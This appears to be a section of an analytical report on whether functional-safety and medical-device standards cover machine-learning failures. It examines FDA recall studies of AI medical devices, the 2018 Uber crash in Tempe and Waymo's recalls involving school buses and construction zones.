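The complaint about similar inputs came from an expert who named two assumptions behind conventional certification. Testers assume that one input can represent a whole group, so if the interlock on the blade machine works at 6 mm, it will very probably work at 7 mm. They also assume that a competent programmer does not make errors that look random. A learned component can violate both assumptions, and explaining the old testing clauses would not make them hold again. The same expert said that developers of ordinary software rarely write these assumptions down either.

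Two other experts said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume the evidence is correct. With explainable AI, an honest manufacturer could submit a false explanation without knowing it. This would be a problem under guidance alone, supplementary requirements or a new process, because all three rely on someone to judge the evidence.

The interviews show that these problems exist but not how common they are. The researchers recruited people from their own networks and asked about explanations, not about particular clauses of ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. They argue that more interviews would have added little because the main opinions converged, but people from the same networks may agree with one another more than the profession as a whole does.

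*Safely Entering the Deep* had earlier reported, based on workshops with car industry experts in Sweden, that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. This criticism concerns the requirements themselves, although it predates ISO/PAS 8800.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer can recall a medical device by correcting it, often through a software update, without taking it back. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44.

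Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that took the same regulatory route. This may exaggerate the difference. Many AI devices were new when the study ended, so their later recalls had not happened yet. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers, but three other research teams obtained counts of a similar size from FDA data:

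| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Recalls | Main finding on causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | 182 | 60% involved errors in diagnosis or measurement |
| Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) | 878 | Not given | 162 | 42% came from software design |
| Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) | 691 | 40 | 113 | 75% involved software |
| Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) | 903 | 43 | Not given | Devices with reported usage problems had a higher risk of recall |

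The data don't support blaming the learned component for most of the software recalls. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen and colleagues list the 42 root causes that appear in the FDA's records. They include mixed-up labels and incorrect expiry dates, but none is specific to training data or a trained model. If a manufacturer had trained a model on too few women, the recorded cause might be "software design", as it might for an ordinary programming mistake. Software design was also the most common cause for software-related devices in general, at 32% of recalls.

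*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives an example of a recall for each of the 40 recalled devices. One device had a short battery life, another had a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease in two others could leave marks on head scans. Several software faults were equally ordinary, such as flipping an image or bringing up a different patient's scan. Only one description, "low sensitivity", clearly fits a weak model, and even that could have another cause.

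The hardware around a model seems to greatly affect how often devices are recalled. Ren and colleagues, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Part of the gap may exist because manufacturers fix some software through updates that nobody labels as recalls. Lee and colleagues note that their own count leaves out such updates.

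Both teams also examined whether clinical testing before sale made recalls less likely. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But after they adjusted for other characteristics, a typical device's estimated risk in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Their statistical method deliberately shrinks weak effects, which may explain some of the narrowing. Testing probably makes recalls less likely, but these studies don't establish by how much.

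ISO 14971 already has a suitable clause for most of the described faults, so guidance on machine learning would add little. A flipped scan, for example, is a foreseeable hazard, and the manufacturer has to verify that its controls prevent it.

Low sensitivity is different because the clause doesn't specify how many patients are enough. Lin and colleagues found that 323 of the 691 FDA summaries gave a sample size. The median was 300 and the smallest was five. If a model gets all five cases right, its developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 45%.

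Reports of individual incidents don't fill the gap either. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 such reports to the FDA. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them, and every report was missing the event's location. Both reports classified as deaths involved a blood glucose monitor, and in both cases the person who reported the death did not indicate that the device had caused it.

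The reporting form covers malfunctions, injuries and deaths. If a model gradually becomes less accurate for one group of patients, the hospital may not see that as a malfunction. Few recalls for poor model performance could therefore mean that the models work well, or that few people notice when they don't.

### The death in Tempe

Crash investigators can reconstruct far more than a recall database contains. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

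The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The system first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. She was not at a crosswalk, and investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. Its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

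At 70 km/h, roughly the speed of the car, a vehicle covers 109 metres in 5.6 seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 27 metres to stop. The car could have stopped easily if it had reacted to the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. With 1.2 seconds' warning, immediate full braking would still have reduced the impact speed to about 26 km/h.

The changing labels suggest a weakness in the perception system, which probably relied at least partly on machine learning. But leaving out people who cross outside a crosswalk was a design decision, and a team writing every rule by hand could have made the same one. The design also gave the changing labels too much influence, since a car can brake for any obstacle in its path, whatever its label.

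The human backup also failed. The test driver was supposed to watch the road and take over, but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture.

A clause requiring developers to identify foreseeable hazards, like the one in ISO 14971, would have covered jaywalking. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 was a poorer fit, because the car had largely behaved as designed. ISO's first SOTIF document came out the year after the crash, and UL 4600 the year after that. The crash is therefore evidence that the car standard of the time needed an addition, though not necessarily one about machine learning. No standard would have helped much if Uber had not carried out the assessment properly.

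### Waymo and the school buses

American law generally requires drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives an unusually clear account of the cause.

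Waymo's cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, these features sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the path. The features had not caused this problem before the release. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

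The prediction software probably used machine learning, though the report does not state this. Either way, the fault came from combining a new component with an old rule, and each might have passed its own tests. Functional safety standards already have a clause on analysing and testing changes, which a medical change control plan would also have covered.

But the clause does not specify how many bus encounters to test. Suppose the new software drove off in one encounter in 100. A test of ten encounters would have missed the fault about nine times in ten, while a test of 300 varied encounters would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. So a company could have followed the clause in good faith and still released the faulty software.

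Waymo's monitoring after release worked fairly quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The violations continued after the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

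At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

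Here the automated system had stopped correctly, and the human backup made the mistake. Developers can foresee that a person looking at a video feed will sometimes be wrong. They could have kept the car stopped until its own sensors no longer detected an extended stop arm, or required a second person to confirm the answer. A standard for the learned component alone would not cover this kind of error, but a hazard analysis of the whole service should.

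Waymo had two more recalls in 2026. One involved cars that, on faster roads, could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault seems to have been a poor decision after successful detection. The other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), affected 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. On 18 May alone, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. The report gives the cause as wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the construction zone, so it does not establish whether perception was at fault.

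### Matching failures to clauses

None of these recall reports names the safety standards Waymo followed. The matches below are therefore inferences from what the documents say about each failure:

| Failure | Likely cause | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images flipped | Ordinary software | Identify foreseeable hazards and verify the controls (ISO 14971) |
| Low sensitivity in a medical device | Possibly the learned component | Verify the controls (ISO 14971), but with no rule on sample size |
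| Uber car hits a pedestrian | Design omission, unstable classification, the organisation and the human backup | Little in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262; SOTIF from 2019 |
| Waymo cars drive off beside school buses | New predictions combined with an old rule | Analyse and test changes (ISO 26262, IEC 61508) |
| Remote assistant gives the wrong answer | Human backup | Hazard analysis of the whole service, including human error |
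| Waymo cars enter construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both | Search for triggering conditions (SOTIF) |

Defenders of guidance alone could use this table to argue that the problem is mostly poor compliance. A general requirement seems to cover every failure except the one in the Uber case, and few of the failures clearly began in a trained model. The argument is reasonable for hazard analysis and change control, where guidance with examples such as remote assistants and flooded roads could help a lot.

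However, hindsight makes the existing clauses look better than they are. After a crash, almost any failure seems foreseeable, and "test the change" seems to include the test that would have caught it. But developers have to choose their tests beforehand, and in the low-sensitivity and school bus cases, the clauses don't help them decide how much testing is enough. Outsiders can't tell from the public documents whether the companies complied with every clause and failed anyway or skipped some.

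### No comparison group

Medical manufacturers disclose only a little more about the standards they use. Lin and colleagues found no reported adherence to any international safety standard in the FDA summaries of 347 of the 691 devices (50.2%). The manufacturers may still have followed such standards, since a public summary can omit much of what a company submits. But unless researchers know which companies followed ISO 14971, they can't compare those companies' recall rates with the rest.

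Comparisons with human drivers do not show whether a different standard would have made robotaxis safer, even if robotaxis are already much safer than people. Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that the company's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026), and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin that morning had human drivers.

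To compare the standards, researchers would need similar products, some developed under guidance alone and some under additional requirements, along with figures on how often people used them. If 6% of devices developed under guidance alone were recalled and additional requirements halved that rate, researchers would need about 750 devices in each group, or 1,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lee and colleagues had only 950 AI devices to study, and manufacturers had developed nearly all of them before ISO published its medical guidance.
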